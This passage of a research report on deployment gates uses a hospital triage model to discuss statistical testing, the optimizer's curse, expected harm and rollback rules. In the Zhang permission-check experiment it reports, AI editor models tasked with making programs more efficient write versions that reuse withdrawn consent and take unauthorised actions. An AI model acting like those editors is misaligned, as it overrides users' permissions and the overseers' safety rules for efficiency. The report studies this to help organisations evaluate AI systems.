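This protection also lowers a good model's chance of passing, from 44% to 26% for a model with a true miss rate of 0.5%. The smallest test that a model can pass grows from 299 urgent messages to 408, with no misses allowed in either case. If the hospital instead split its data, and happened to choose the good model using the first 200 messages, that model would have a 43% chance of passing on the other 800. Splitting is therefore attractive when an organisation already has a good idea which candidate is best.

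Fixed sequence testing also lets an organisation in that position avoid the correction without splitting its data. The organisation must rank the candidates before it sees any test results, so that luck in the test doesn't decide which goes first. It then tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. If the hospital ranked C first, C could pass with four misses. But C actually had nine, so testing would stop and neither A nor B could pass, however well they had done.

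This approach is most useful for choosing among settings of a single model. In one photograph-labelling experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested 1,001 thresholds with δ at 10%, so the Bonferroni correction required a p-value below 0.0001. This requirement was far stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds give almost the same results. Testing the thresholds in order let them certify much more useful ones.

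The hospital could do the same with C. If C flagged messages at a lower score, it would miss fewer emergencies but send nurses more routine messages. Flagging every message would bring the miss rate to zero but save no work, so the hospital would need a second condition limiting how many messages C may flag. With several conditions, the method takes the largest p-value for each setting, so a setting has to pass them all. Adding conditions requires no further correction, because each one only makes it harder for a setting to pass. If C's miss rate falls below 1% only when it flags most of the messages, as happened with the two most sensitive set-ups in Basu and colleagues' trial, the set will still be empty. But the hospital will have learned that C could meet the safety limit if more nurses were available.

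### Keeping a standard unless a rival is better

Researchers who use simulation to compare designs, for instance of factories or queues, often already have a design and want to replace it only if another is clearly better. In 1978 Robert Bechhofer and Bruce Turnbull published procedures for comparing several options with a fixed standard. The procedures may choose none of the options, so with k options there are k + 1 possible decisions. In 2001 Barry Nelson and David Goldsman developed versions for computer simulations, in which the standard can be a system with uncertain performance.

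The researcher first decides on the smallest improvement that matters. The procedure then offers two guarantees, here with typical figures:

- If no rival is better than the standard, it keeps the standard at least 95% of the time.
- If one rival beats the standard and every other rival by at least the chosen improvement, it selects that rival at least 90% of the time.

The second guarantee rules out a procedure that always keeps the standard, and a Seldonian algorithm has no similar guarantee. To get this guarantee, the researcher has to collect as much data as the procedure requires. Nelson and Goldsman's versions work in two stages. The researcher first takes a small sample to see how much the results vary, then uses it to calculate how many more runs are necessary.

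Suppose the hospital's incumbent is the standard and missed 20 of the 1,000 urgent messages, while C missed nine. If the two models missed none of the same messages, a one-sided test of whether C is better gives a p-value of 0.031. That is below the 0.05 limit that would apply if C were the only candidate, but above the corrected limit of 0.0167 for three candidates. A and B did worse than C, so the hospital would keep the incumbent.

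The answer changes if the two models tend to miss the same messages, because the comparison depends only on messages that one model caught and the other missed. If at least four of C's nine misses were also among the incumbent's 20, the p-value would fall to 0.013 or lower and C would replace the incumbent. It is therefore usually better to test every system on the same cases and record which cases each system missed, as well as the totals. Nelson and Goldsman warn that the equivalent practice in simulation can sometimes be counterproductive in comparisons with a standard.

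If the hospital tested each system on a different set of messages, it would need about 3,400 urgent messages per system, more than a month's worth, to have a 90% chance of showing that a model with a 1% miss rate beats an incumbent with a 2% miss rate.

This method always gives the hospital something to run, but like any relative criterion, it doesn't ensure that the standard or its replacement is safe. The hospital can address this by using the 1% limit as the fixed standard, but then if the method chooses none of the candidates, the hospital must again decide what to run.

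Repeating the comparison also risks bio-creep. *TAME* (2026), a study of self-improving AI systems, finds that losses can accumulate when each new version has to match only the current one on several measures.

### When an AI model makes the choice

The methods so far use a formula to decide whether to choose none of the candidates. Many organisations now let an AI model pick from a list, for example to send a request to the right department or a suitable model. The list often includes an option such as "Other" for requests that fit nowhere else.

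Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested how reliably models use that option in *Lost in the Fallback* (2026). They studied four small models (about 4 billion parameters each) that choose from a list instead of writing text. The 1,335 test inputs came from three public collections: requests to a digital assistant, questions from bank customers, and general factual questions. For each input, the model had to choose the right category from 15 regular categories and one fallback.

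The researchers gave the models four versions of each input. In two, the list included the correct category. In the other two, a wrong category replaced it, which made the fallback the right answer. The researchers also described the fallback in two equivalent ways, either naming all the categories it covered or saying it covered everything not on the list.

The models got all four versions right for between 18% and 81% of inputs, depending on the model and the collection. The main difficulty was often choosing the fallback rather than understanding the input. Intern-Decision, for example, had correctly classified 329 of the factual questions in a separate task. It chose the right category for 98% of these when that category was on the list. When the right answer was a fallback described as covering everything not on the list, it chose the fallback only 23% of the time.

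Telling a model the correct category didn't reliably solve the problem. With that help, another model, JevK5, made no mistakes on the factual questions when the right category was on the list. When it wasn't, JevK5 chose the fallback 71% of the time under one description and 15% under the other. The position of the fallback in the list also affected how often JevK5 chose it.

Xie and colleagues then changed the rule for turning the models' scores into choices to make the fallback easier to select. On the factual questions, Intern-Decision chose the fallback in 76% of the cases that called for it, up from 23%. But it also chose the fallback in 21% of the other cases, up from 1.4%.

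Whether that is an improvement depends on how often "none" is the right answer and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose "none" is right in 100 of 1,000 choices. Under the original rule, the model would miss about 77 of those and choose the fallback needlessly 13 times. Under the new rule, it would miss 24 and choose the fallback needlessly about 185 times. The change is then worthwhile if a missed fallback does more than about three times as much harm as a needless one. It may well do if a missed fallback means deploying an unsafe system and a needless one means a few days' delay.

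Another remedy is to have ordinary software check whether the right option is available. In one test, Intern-Decision only named the category of each factual question, and a fixed rule then checked whether that category was on the list. The result was correct both with and without the category on the list for 66% of the questions, up from 21%. However, 23% of questions were still sent to the fallback unnecessarily because Intern-Decision had put them in the wrong category.

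These were small models sorting short requests, so the error rates may not carry over to larger models or to deployment decisions. Still, an organisation has little reason to risk such errors when the criteria are numerical. The hospital could use an AI model to summarise the test reports for A, B and C, but a few lines of ordinary code can compare the three p-values with 0.0167 and return "none" whenever all three are too high.

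## Whether to deploy the best of the failed candidates

Candidate C missed fewer urgent messages than A or B, and its observed miss rate of 0.9% is below the hospital's 1% limit. The hospital could deploy C as an exception, on the grounds that it has to use something and C did best.

### Why the best score is usually too good

Suppose the hospital tested ten models, each with a true miss rate of 1.5% of urgent messages. On a test of 1,000 messages, each model would miss 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8 by chance. If the models' errors are independent, the best result of the ten will average 9.4 misses, or 0.94%. The model with the best result would do at least as well as C did about half the time. Once in use, it would still miss 1.5 emergencies a day on average.

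Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when every estimate is unbiased. An option can come first because it is good or because the errors in its estimate were favourable, and choosing the top option selects for both. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options, it is too high by about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

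The bias shrinks as the real differences between options grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When three options are one standard deviation apart, the best one has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

The hospital's gate protects well against this kind of luck. A model needs four misses or fewer to pass, and the chance that any of the ten would pass is under 1%. An organisation that deploys the best of its failed candidates gives up this protection.

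Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each result with what the organisation already knew about such options. This moves extreme results towards the average, and moves them further when the test was small. In a simple version,

adjusted rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average rate, where w = T² / (T² + S²)

T is the standard deviation of the models' true miss rates, and S is the standard deviation that luck adds to a test result. If the models differ a lot, w is close to 1 and each estimate stays close to the observed rate. If they are all equally good, w is 0 and every estimate becomes the average, which is the right answer for the ten identical models.

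A, B and C missed 1.2% on average. For a model with that miss rate, chance typically moves the result of a 1,000-message test up or down by about 0.34 percentage points. If the hospital knows from earlier purchases that the miss rates of such models typically differ by about 0.3 points, w is 0.43 and C's adjusted rate is 1.07%. C is still the best of the three, but its estimated miss rate is now above the limit.

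The adjustment can also change the ranking. Suppose a fourth model missed one message in a test of only 200. Its observed rate of 0.5% is lower than C's, but its adjusted rate is 1.11%, because such a small test provides little evidence about the model's true rate.

The weak point is the value of T, which can't be determined from only three candidates. The scores of A, B and C differ by slightly less than chance alone would typically produce, so their true rates may be identical, in which case the best estimate of C's rate is 1.2%. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers another method, which corrects the winner's confidence interval for selection and still works when the candidates' errors are related.

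Testing C again on new messages would remove the effect of luck, but its score might still be too high for other reasons. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model is accurate on average and the analyst has split the data properly, yet the option the model ranks first achieves nothing, because the model is wrong about that option. Something similar could happen if the hospital used an AI grader to decide which test messages were urgent. The winner may be the candidate that makes the same mistakes as the grader, and new messages marked by the same grader wouldn't reveal them.

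This doesn't make C the wrong choice among the three. Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is the optimistic estimate, not the decision. But a hospital that deploys C should plan for at least 1.1 missed emergencies a day, not 0.9.

### Better than the others, but not good enough

A ranking, like a weighted score, puts something at the top even when every candidate is poor. Huang and colleagues work out that checking basic requirements before ranking is safer if running an unfit model does more harm than choosing the wrong one among the fit models. In their driving tests, models that didn't suit the vehicle's sensors collided on 80% to 90% of routes, while mistakes in ranking the suitable models lowered the driving score by 0.18 to 0.48 points. These figures are in different units, so they can't be compared exactly, but crashing on most routes is clearly worse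 than losing a fraction of a point.

That result assumes at least one model is fit. If none is, the result is a reason not to trust the top score, but it doesn't establish that refusing every model is better. The hospital's ranking has a similar limit. C can rank first without being safe enough, and the nurses or the old model might do as much harm as C or more, even though C failed.

### The effect on suppliers

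Deploying a failed candidate also affects the next round of candidates. C's supplier has to reduce the miss rate to make a sale if the hospital enforces its limit, but only has to stay ahead of A and B if the hospital always buys the best model on offer. Under the second policy, a supplier without rivals would have no need to improve. Suppliers would also have a reason to enter many versions, since the top score in a larger group tends to owe more to luck.

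This argument holds only if suppliers can meet the limit at a cost that the sale would repay. If nobody can meet the limit, enforcing it gives suppliers no more reason to try than ignoring it would. One hospital may also be too small a customer to influence what suppliers build, though a national health service could.

Suppliers must also believe the threat. If they know that the hospital can't cope without a model, they will expect it to deploy one that failed, despite its policy. A workable baseline therefore strengthens the hospital's bargaining position as well as protecting its patients.

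### When refusing does more harm

The case for deploying C is that patients may be worse off without it. To check this, the hospital can estimate the harm from each arrangement in the same units:

H = N × (m + q × v)

- N is the number of urgent messages a day, here 100.
- m is the share that the arrangement wrongly treats as routine, so that they wait until the next day.
- q is the share that somebody recognises as urgent, but only after more than an hour.
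- v is the harm from such a delay, as a fraction of the harm from a miss.

C is the better choice if its H is lower than the baseline's. Suppose nurses who read everything in order of arrival miss only 0.2% of urgent messages, and a delay does a tenth as much harm as a miss. Suppose also that C's flagged messages always reach a nurse within the hour, so its q is zero. C's harm is then about 1.1 a day on the adjusted estimate, or 1.6 at the upper 95% bound.

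| Urgent messages that nurses read late | Nurses' harm, in missed emergencies a day | Arrangement with less expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | C, even at its upper bound |
| 10% | 1.2 | C on the adjusted estimate, nurses at C's upper bound |
| 4% | 0.6 | Nurses |

So a failed candidate can beat accurate people if those people are slow enough. But the result depends heavily on v. If a delay did only a fiftieth as much harm as a miss, the nurses' figure in the first row would fall to 0.6, and the nurses would be the better choice. Clinicians have to estimate v from what happens to patients who wait, because no test of C can measure it.

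The comparison with the incumbent is easier. If the old model misses 20 urgent messages in 1,000, its expected harm is 2.0 a day, against 1.1 for C. The significance test in the previous section would have kept the incumbent because it puts the burden of proof on the new model. Comparing expected harm doesn't put that burden on either model. If the hospital is going to run one of the two anyway, it is hard to defend rejecting C for missing too many emergencies and then keeping a model that probably misses more.

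A system often causes less of one kind of harm than the alternative but more of another. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* compared an AI model with ten radiologists on X-rays from 1,827 people, of whom 10.5% had tuberculosis (TB). The AI caught 87% of the cases and the radiologists caught 76%, but the AI correctly cleared 70% of the people without TB, while the radiologists cleared 82%. For every 1,000 people, the AI would find about 12 more cases than the radiologists and raise about 107 more false alarms. The AI therefore does less harm if missing a case is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

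This comparison is between C and what the same patients would get instead. It differs from the marginal-risk argument, in which AI developers say that a deployment adds little risk because other developers' systems already pose the same risk. The hospital could also deploy C with restrictions, which might lower its harm further.

### Criteria stricter than human performance

A candidate can fail the safety criteria and still be better than the people who do the work now. RAND, a US research organisation, used modelling to compare allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, which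 describes RAND's comparison of 500 scenarios, attributes part of the gain to the cars improving faster once they are in use.

These results come from a model that assumes the cars are already safer than people. They support relaxing a limit that is stricter than human performance, but not deploying a system that might be worse than people. Learning from mistakes also requires somebody to notice them. A crash is obvious, but the hospital won't know that C missed an emergency unless someone checks the messages that C marked as routine.

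The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a real case of this kind with software that reads chest X-rays for TB. In 2014 it had set targets for screening tests, which were to catch at least 90% of cases and correctly clear at least 70% of people without the disease. WHO's consolidated guidelines on tuberculosis screening (2021) then considered three independent evaluations of three products. For screening people who had not sought care, the results were:

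| Reader | TB cases caught | People without TB correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| WHO target | Over 90% | Over 70% |
| Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Human readers | 82–93% | 14–63% |

Neither the products nor the human readers met the second target in any of the evaluations. WHO still recommended allowing software to replace human readers, but it made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Its experts saw little difference in accuracy between the two. They also noted that radiologists are scarce in many places, and that the general practitioners who often read X-rays there may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations. But the software couldn't detect lung diseases other than TB.

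WHO had experts assess the products without knowing their names, instead of simply choosing the top scorer. Its recommendation covers only products that perform at least as well as the ones the experts reviewed. In effect, WHO replaced an absolute criterion that no product met with a relative one that a poor product could still fail.

In *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) give stronger evidence that software can fail WHO's target and still do better than radiologists. They tested five products on X-rays from 23,954 people at screening centres in Dhaka, nearly all of whom had symptoms. All five did better than the three radiologists who had read the same X-rays, but only two met the target. When set to catch 90% of cases, the other three correctly cleared 61% to 67% of people without TB. A clinic that could obtain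 only those three would have had no eligible product, yet any of them would have been a better choice than the radiologists.

Stop TB Partnership's *The results are in* (2021) calls the same target "aspirational", which is a good reason not to make it a requirement for deployment. WHO (2025) says it published the 2014 targets to encourage the development of better tools, and a target that suits that purpose may be too high as a minimum for use.

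WHO's decision doesn't seem to have stopped suppliers from trying. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO invited manufacturers to submit products for a new evaluation in 2024, and that six products met its performance standards. This is only weak evidence against the incentive argument, because the suppliers were also competing with one another and still had a standard to meet.

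### Facts that should decide the matter

For ordinary errors that the hospital can count, expected harm is a better guide than the gate result alone. The hospital can correct C's score for luck, and it can answer the objection that a ranking proves nothing by comparing C with the baseline. The effect on suppliers is still a reason to make the exception temporary. But the comparison depends on accurate figures, and the baseline's figures are often the least reliable.

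In the evaluations above from WHO's guidelines, human readers correctly cleared at most 63% of people without TB when screening. Elsewhere, the guidelines pool 22 studies of chest X-ray screening, in which looking for any abnormality caught 94% of cases and correctly cleared 89% of people without TB. By those figures, the target was no stricter than human performance. The evaluations are better evidence for comparing software with people, since both read X-rays from the same studies, but the gap shows how much a comparison with human performance depends on the source of the human figure. The hospital should therefore measure how its nurses perform at full workload before it uses their slowness to justify C. Recording arrival and reading times for a week would show which row of the earlier table applies.

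Mistakes also matter less if somebody can correct them. A false alarm in TB screening leads to a further test before any treatment, so WHO was lenient about the error that is easier to correct. A missed emergency may do permanent harm. The hospital can still stop using C, which limits the damage if it discovers the problem in time. Suppose nurses read 10% of urgent messages late and C's true miss rate is 1.6%. The extra harm from using C instead of the nurses is then equivalent to 0.4 missed emergencies a day, or 12 in total if the hospital takes 30 days to discover the problem.

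A system can reduce total harm while shifting some of it from one group to another. Suppose that ten of the 100 daily urgent messages are in Spanish, and that C misses 5% of those and 0.44% of the rest. It would miss 0.9 a day, as in its test. If the nurses' harm is 1.2 a day and falls equally on everyone, C causes less harm overall but about four times as much to patients who write in Spanish. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a deployment must be acceptable to every affected group. Each group has its own measure and its own minimum, which it may set by reference to the current system.

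Whether people have consented to the risk also matters. In 2012 the FDA considered a home HIV test that was less sensitive than the version used by professionals. According to the HIV magazine POZ, an FDA analysis estimated that nearly 3 million people would use the test and that it might identify 45,000 people living with HIV. FDA reviewers weighed this benefit against the infected users who would get a false negative result (Medical Xpress, 2012). Those users would at least have chosen the test and could read its warnings, although their partners would not have chosen it. The hospital's patients don't choose C and may not know that it exists, so the hospital needs stronger evidence that they will benefit.

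The expected-harm comparison is least reliable for rare, severe failures. Suppose a fault made C mark every message as routine for one whole day in every 100. That would add an average of one missed emergency a day and nearly double C's expected harm. The test of 1,000 messages gives no information about such a fault. Nurses also make mistakes, but they are unlikely to all make the same one on the same day.

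More testing may not help. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without failures should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model causes harm in either one in 1,000 cases or one in 2,000, and the tester thinks the two equally likely. After 520 cases without harm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the higher rate is still twice the lower but is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 cases without harm can't halve the odds in its favour. When a failure that rare would be catastrophic, the organisation has no sound estimate to use in the comparison. It should then not deploy the candidate unless other evidence, such as a design that makes the failure impossible, rules out the worst case.

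## What keeps running after every candidate is rejected

The hospital may need weeks to decide whether to make an exception for C, and its supplier may need months to build something better. Until then, the hospital needs a rule for what runs.

### Four rules

An organisation can follow one of four rules when no system passes the gate:

- Keep the incumbent.
- Restore the original version.
- Return to the latest earlier version that passes the current tests (validated rollback).
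- Pause, and run nothing until a system passes.

Suppose an organisation retests its incumbent in every round, together with any new candidates. Write xₜ for the system that runs after round t, and Eₜ for the systems that pass in that round. The keep rule, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is then

xₜ = the best member of Eₜ, if Eₜ is not empty

xₜ = xₜ₋₁, if Eₜ is empty

The incumbent, xₜ₋₁, took the same tests as the candidates, so an empty Eₜ means it failed too. The second line of the rule keeps it running anyway, and the rule sets no limit on how many rounds in a row this can happen.

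Keeping the incumbent when a candidate fails is a popular rule because it is often right. A candidate's failure is no reason to remove an incumbent that still passes, but many procedures never check whether it does. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a procedure that strictly tests an agent's changes to itself and keeps the incumbent if a change fails or the evidence is inconclusive. The procedure compares each change with the incumbent but has no step for checking whether the incumbent itself is acceptable. *AutoRefine* (2026), a system that builds reusable instructions for agents, also leaves the active version unchanged when a new one does worse or only ties.

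### An experiment with permission checks

Zhang and colleagues compared the rules using small programs that decide whether an AI agent may act. The four kinds of task were opening a user's session data, writing files inside a permitted folder, using a tool that needs approval, and acting with a user's consent. Each history in the main study began with a correct program. In every round, an AI model called the editor proposed two new versions. Its usual instructions were to make the program more efficient without breaking any permission rules. The main study used three editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder), and further experiments added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

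Asking a user for consent used 12 units and acting used one, so a program could save many units by reusing an earlier answer. In one recorded case, the user withdrew consent after two of four requests to publish something. The faulty program asked once and published all four times, using 16 units. A repaired version asked every time and published twice, using 50.

Each test was a sequence of requests mixed with events such as a withdrawal of consent. The researchers wrote three separate sets of 24 tests for each starting program:

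- The public tests determined which programs passed, and the editor saw the results.
- The audit tests provided an extra check for rollback.
- The hidden tests measured the outcome and had no influence on which program ran.

The test environment kept its own record of every action, so a program couldn't hide an unauthorised action by leaving it out of its output. To count as fully correct, a program also had to complete the permitted work, so it couldn't pass by refusing every request.

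In most versions of the experiment, the gate used 12 of the 24 public tests for the first three rounds and all 24 from the fourth. Some unsafe programs therefore came into use early and failed once the gate became stricter. The hospital's incumbent also came into use under a looser standard and fails the stricter one.

### What ran when nothing passed

To isolate the effect of the rule, the researchers applied different rules to the same test results from 432 recorded pools, each containing an incumbent and its two proposed replacements. In 25 pools, none of the three programs passed. Keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running in 14 of these and a program with some other error in the remaining 11. Restoring the original gave a correct program in all 25.

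The 14 unsafe cases came from only three histories, all edited by Qwen3 Coder, so they are repeated observations of a few failures. They show what the keep rule does but are poor evidence of how often it does harm.

A second comparison used two stronger editors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which each proposed two repairs for each of the same 42 unsafe programs. Both proposals failed for six programs with GPT and eight with Sonnet. In these cases, reverting to the original always restored safety, and keeping the incumbent never did.

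Those percentages were almost guaranteed, because the incumbents were known to be unsafe and the originals were known to be correct. The frequency of the problem is more informative. Even with the full test results, the two editors failed to produce an acceptable replacement on the first attempt for 14% and 19% of the programs, and something has to run while the editor tries again.

Failures can last much longer than one round. In one history edited by Devstral 2, a program that reused old consent came into use in the third round, after it cut the running cost from 1,584 units to 396. From the fourth round, it and every proposed replacement failed the full tests, and it was still running when the experiment ended after the twelfth. It took 15 unauthorised actions in the hidden tests. Validated rollback started from the same original program and stayed correct throughout.

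### Why an old pass is not a current pass

Returning to an earlier version may be unsafe even if it passed its tests at the time, because the requirements may have changed since then. Zhang and colleagues studied this by adding a new rule partway through an experiment. In one version, the rule made a permission depend on another permission further up a chain. If somebody withdrew the upper permission, the lower one became invalid, although its own record did not change. A program that checked only the lower record would keep acting on the invalid permission.

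Many AI systems that improve programs keep an archive of earlier versions and their scores. The researchers used parts of two of these systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, to produce 48 histories, and introduced the new rule after eight edits. They then chose a program from each archive in two ways:

| How the program was chosen | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
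|---|---|---|
| By its stored score | 22 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| By the current tests | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

Every archive that yielded an unsafe program on the main tests also contained a correct one. In one case, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108, although its score under the new rule was zero. The archive also contained correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but the old score kept the faulty program in first place until the experiment ended at the hundredth edit. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to a correct program before the editor had written any new code.

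Six programs chosen using the current tests still failed on unfamiliar combinations of events. Retesting therefore protects only against failures the current tests can detect.

All 22 unsafe programs came from histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had produced no lasting failures when the rules stayed the same. Its optimisations were correct when it made them, but they relied on an assumption that the new rule broke. A more capable editor may therefore produce fewer failed proposals without removing the need to retest old versions.

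The researchers also checked the obvious shortcut of returning to the latest version that had passed all the old tests. In a separate set of 72 histories, again with a new rule, this would have restored a faulty program almost half the time. Under the new rule, 20 of the versions were unsafe, 15 had other errors and 37 were correct.

In the same 72 histories, the original program was always correct, because it checked the full permission on every request. An organisation can't assume that its own first version is equally robust.

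### When only pausing is left

Restoring the original fails if the original also breaks the new rule. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a receipt requirement that no earlier program met, including the original. Validated rollback had no valid program to return to in any of the 24 histories, so it would pause unless one of the new proposals passed.

In 23 histories, the editor produced a correct program in the first round of repairs. In the remaining one, it needed two rounds. The keep rule ran an unsafe program for that extra round, while the alternative paused. Pausing prevented unauthorised actions but left the permitted work undone.

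A pause is practical if the repair is quick and the delay does little harm. Elsewhere, the repair may be slow and the delay harmful. The hospital, for example, can't expect a supplier to rebuild a model in one round of automatic edits, and its urgent messages can't wait.

### The cost of a safe rule

In the main study, which followed 288 starting programs through 12 rounds, validated rollback didn't keep sending the organisation back to an expensive original. It ended with a correct program in every case, and these programs cost 43.5% less to run than the originals on average. The saving ranged from 22% for tool approval to 78% for session data.

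The keep rule with the weaker early gate saved more (60.9%), but 65 of its 288 final programs were unsafe. Some of the saving came from leaving out checks the programs needed.

The 43.5% excludes the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work before the next round, testing cost more than the new versions saved. With 100 batches per round, the total cost, including tests, was about 35% lower than running the original. An organisation that rarely uses a system, or updates it constantly, might save nothing.

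Comparing against the original also makes the savings look larger, because half of the originals contained redundant checks. In the study of archives, the median saving was 47.9% against an original with redundant checks, but 16.6% against a program that checked permission once for each request.

Using all the public tests from the first round worked as well as rollback. Every final program was correct, and the average saving was 43.4%. If a gate is strict from the start and the requirements don't change, there should always be an incumbent that passes, so the four rules are rarely needed. They matter most when an organisation tightens its criteria, learns of a new danger or finds a gap in its tests.

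### What the results mean for other organisations

The study's largest limitation is that the original programs in its main experiments were correct. This guaranteed that the second rule would work when requirements did not change, and gave validated rollback a good version to find. Few organisations have such a version, and the first model a hospital buys, for example, is more likely to be its worst than its safest.

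The researchers also assumed that the tests judged each program correctly. A permission is either valid or not, so a test can settle whether an action was allowed. But the hospital has only a sample of messages and the judgement of the people who labelled them, so an old version might pass by luck. The programs were small, and the researchers counted operations rather than measuring money or time.

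The flaw in the keep rule doesn't depend on these assumptions, and it would affect the hospital too. Suppose the hospital has used three systems. The first was a list of keywords, and the second was a cautious model that flagged half of all messages. The hospital replaced the second because it saved the nurses too little work. The third is the incumbent. The hospital tests all three on the same 1,000 urgent messages it used for A, B and C.

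| Rule | What runs at the hospital | Urgent messages missed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | The current model | 20 of 1,000 |
| Restore the original | The keyword list | 30 of 1,000 |
| Validated rollback | The cautious model | 2 of 1,000 |
| Pause | No model, so nurses read everything | Not yet tested |

Keeping the incumbent would mean about two missed emergencies a day, and restoring the original would mean three. Only validated rollback finds a model that meets the 1% limit.

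The hospital has now tested six systems on the same messages, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold for each one to 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. The cautious model's two misses give a p-value of 0.0027, which is below the threshold. With three misses the p-value would be 0.010, and the hospital would have had to reject the model.

With the cautious model, nurses would have 1,000 flagged messages a day to read first, and some of the urgent ones might wait more than an hour. The gate doesn't measure that delay, so the hospital should estimate it before switching, as it would for nurses working alone.

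If the cautious model had missed ten messages, validated rollback would have ended in a pause. If the nurses were then too slow, the remaining choices would be to run C within limits or to keep the incumbent for a fixed period with a named person's approval. C would be the better choice based on the earlier estimates, but it would not be an option under any of the four rules because it failed the gate.

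### Old versions that no longer work

Validated rollback also requires that the old version can still run. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, an account of practice at Amazon, the most common reason a rollback is impossible is a change to the format in which programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing its files, the old one can't read anything saved since the change.

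Amazon's engineers avoid this by splitting the change in two. They first install a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. After a few days without problems, they install a version that writes the new format. They can then safely undo the second step, because the version from the first step can read both formats. They can't undo both steps, because the original version can't read the new format. They also rehearse the whole process on test servers by installing the new version on half the servers, then on the rest, and then going back.

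A change in the format of a machine learning model's input may not cause a visible error. In *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning*, Yan describes a website that renames the options in a form from "male" and "female" to "Male" and "Female". The software that prepares data for the model doesn't recognise the new values and replaces them with blanks. If the hospital had renamed its wards since it last used the cautious model, the model might lose information in the same way and still return an answer for every message. The hospital should therefore test the model on recent messages that pass through the current software, rather than on an old file of prepared data.

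Lonkar points out that if a new version of an AI agent has changed what the agent stores in memory, going back may require an earlier copy of that memory or a way to convert it. Anything the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending a payment, needs a separate correction, and some actions can't be undone. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of robot software, reports that restoring an earlier version didn't rebuild the stored record of its best result, so later comparisons could use the score of a version that was no longer there.

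A rollback that nobody has rehearsed can make a failure worse. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that began sending millions of unintended orders. According to SiliconANGLE (2013), staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and incoming orders then activated obsolete code on those servers as well. The SEC, the US financial markets regulator, put the firm's loss at more than $460 million.

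### Old versions with known security flaws

An old version may contain security flaws that a later one fixed. MITRE's *TID-216*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, describes attackers who install outdated software on a device to exploit its known weaknesses. Manufacturers can block such downgrades, but the same protection may stop the owner from returning to the last version that worked.

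MITRE's *MID-030* compares two designs. One blocks the old version as soon as the new one has started successfully, so attackers can't return to it, but neither can the owner if a fault appears later. The other blocks the old version only after a management service confirms that the new one has no known faults. Until then, both the owner and an attacker can return to the old version. The second design suits an organisation that wants to try out a new version first, provided the trial is short.

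Validated rollback requires the current tests to cover security flaws found since the old version was last in use. The hospital's gate measures only missed messages, so it would pass the cautious model even if the surrounding software had a flaw that exposed patients' records.

### Models that the supplier has withdrawn

An organisation that rents a model from an AI company can lose access to the old version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and that requests to retired models fail. On November 30, 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the editors in the experiments above, stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms.

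OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants. It plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. When a model shuts down, customers also lose any versions of it they have trained further on their own data. If the cautious model were a version of GPT-4o trained on the hospital's messages, the hospital would need another fallback by mid-January 2027.

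Saving the old instructions and settings doesn't solve this, because running them on a newer model would create a new candidate that has to pass the gate. The hospital could avoid the problem by running a model on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain that model. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. An organisation whose fallback is a rented model should record the retirement date next to the test result and replace the fallback before then.

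### Staff who have lost practice

People can also become a weaker fallback if they stop doing the work unaided. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured a loss of skill directly, in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies without AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

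That is a large drop, but the study only compared two periods, and differences in the patients or the season may explain part of it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors also did no worse afterwards, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

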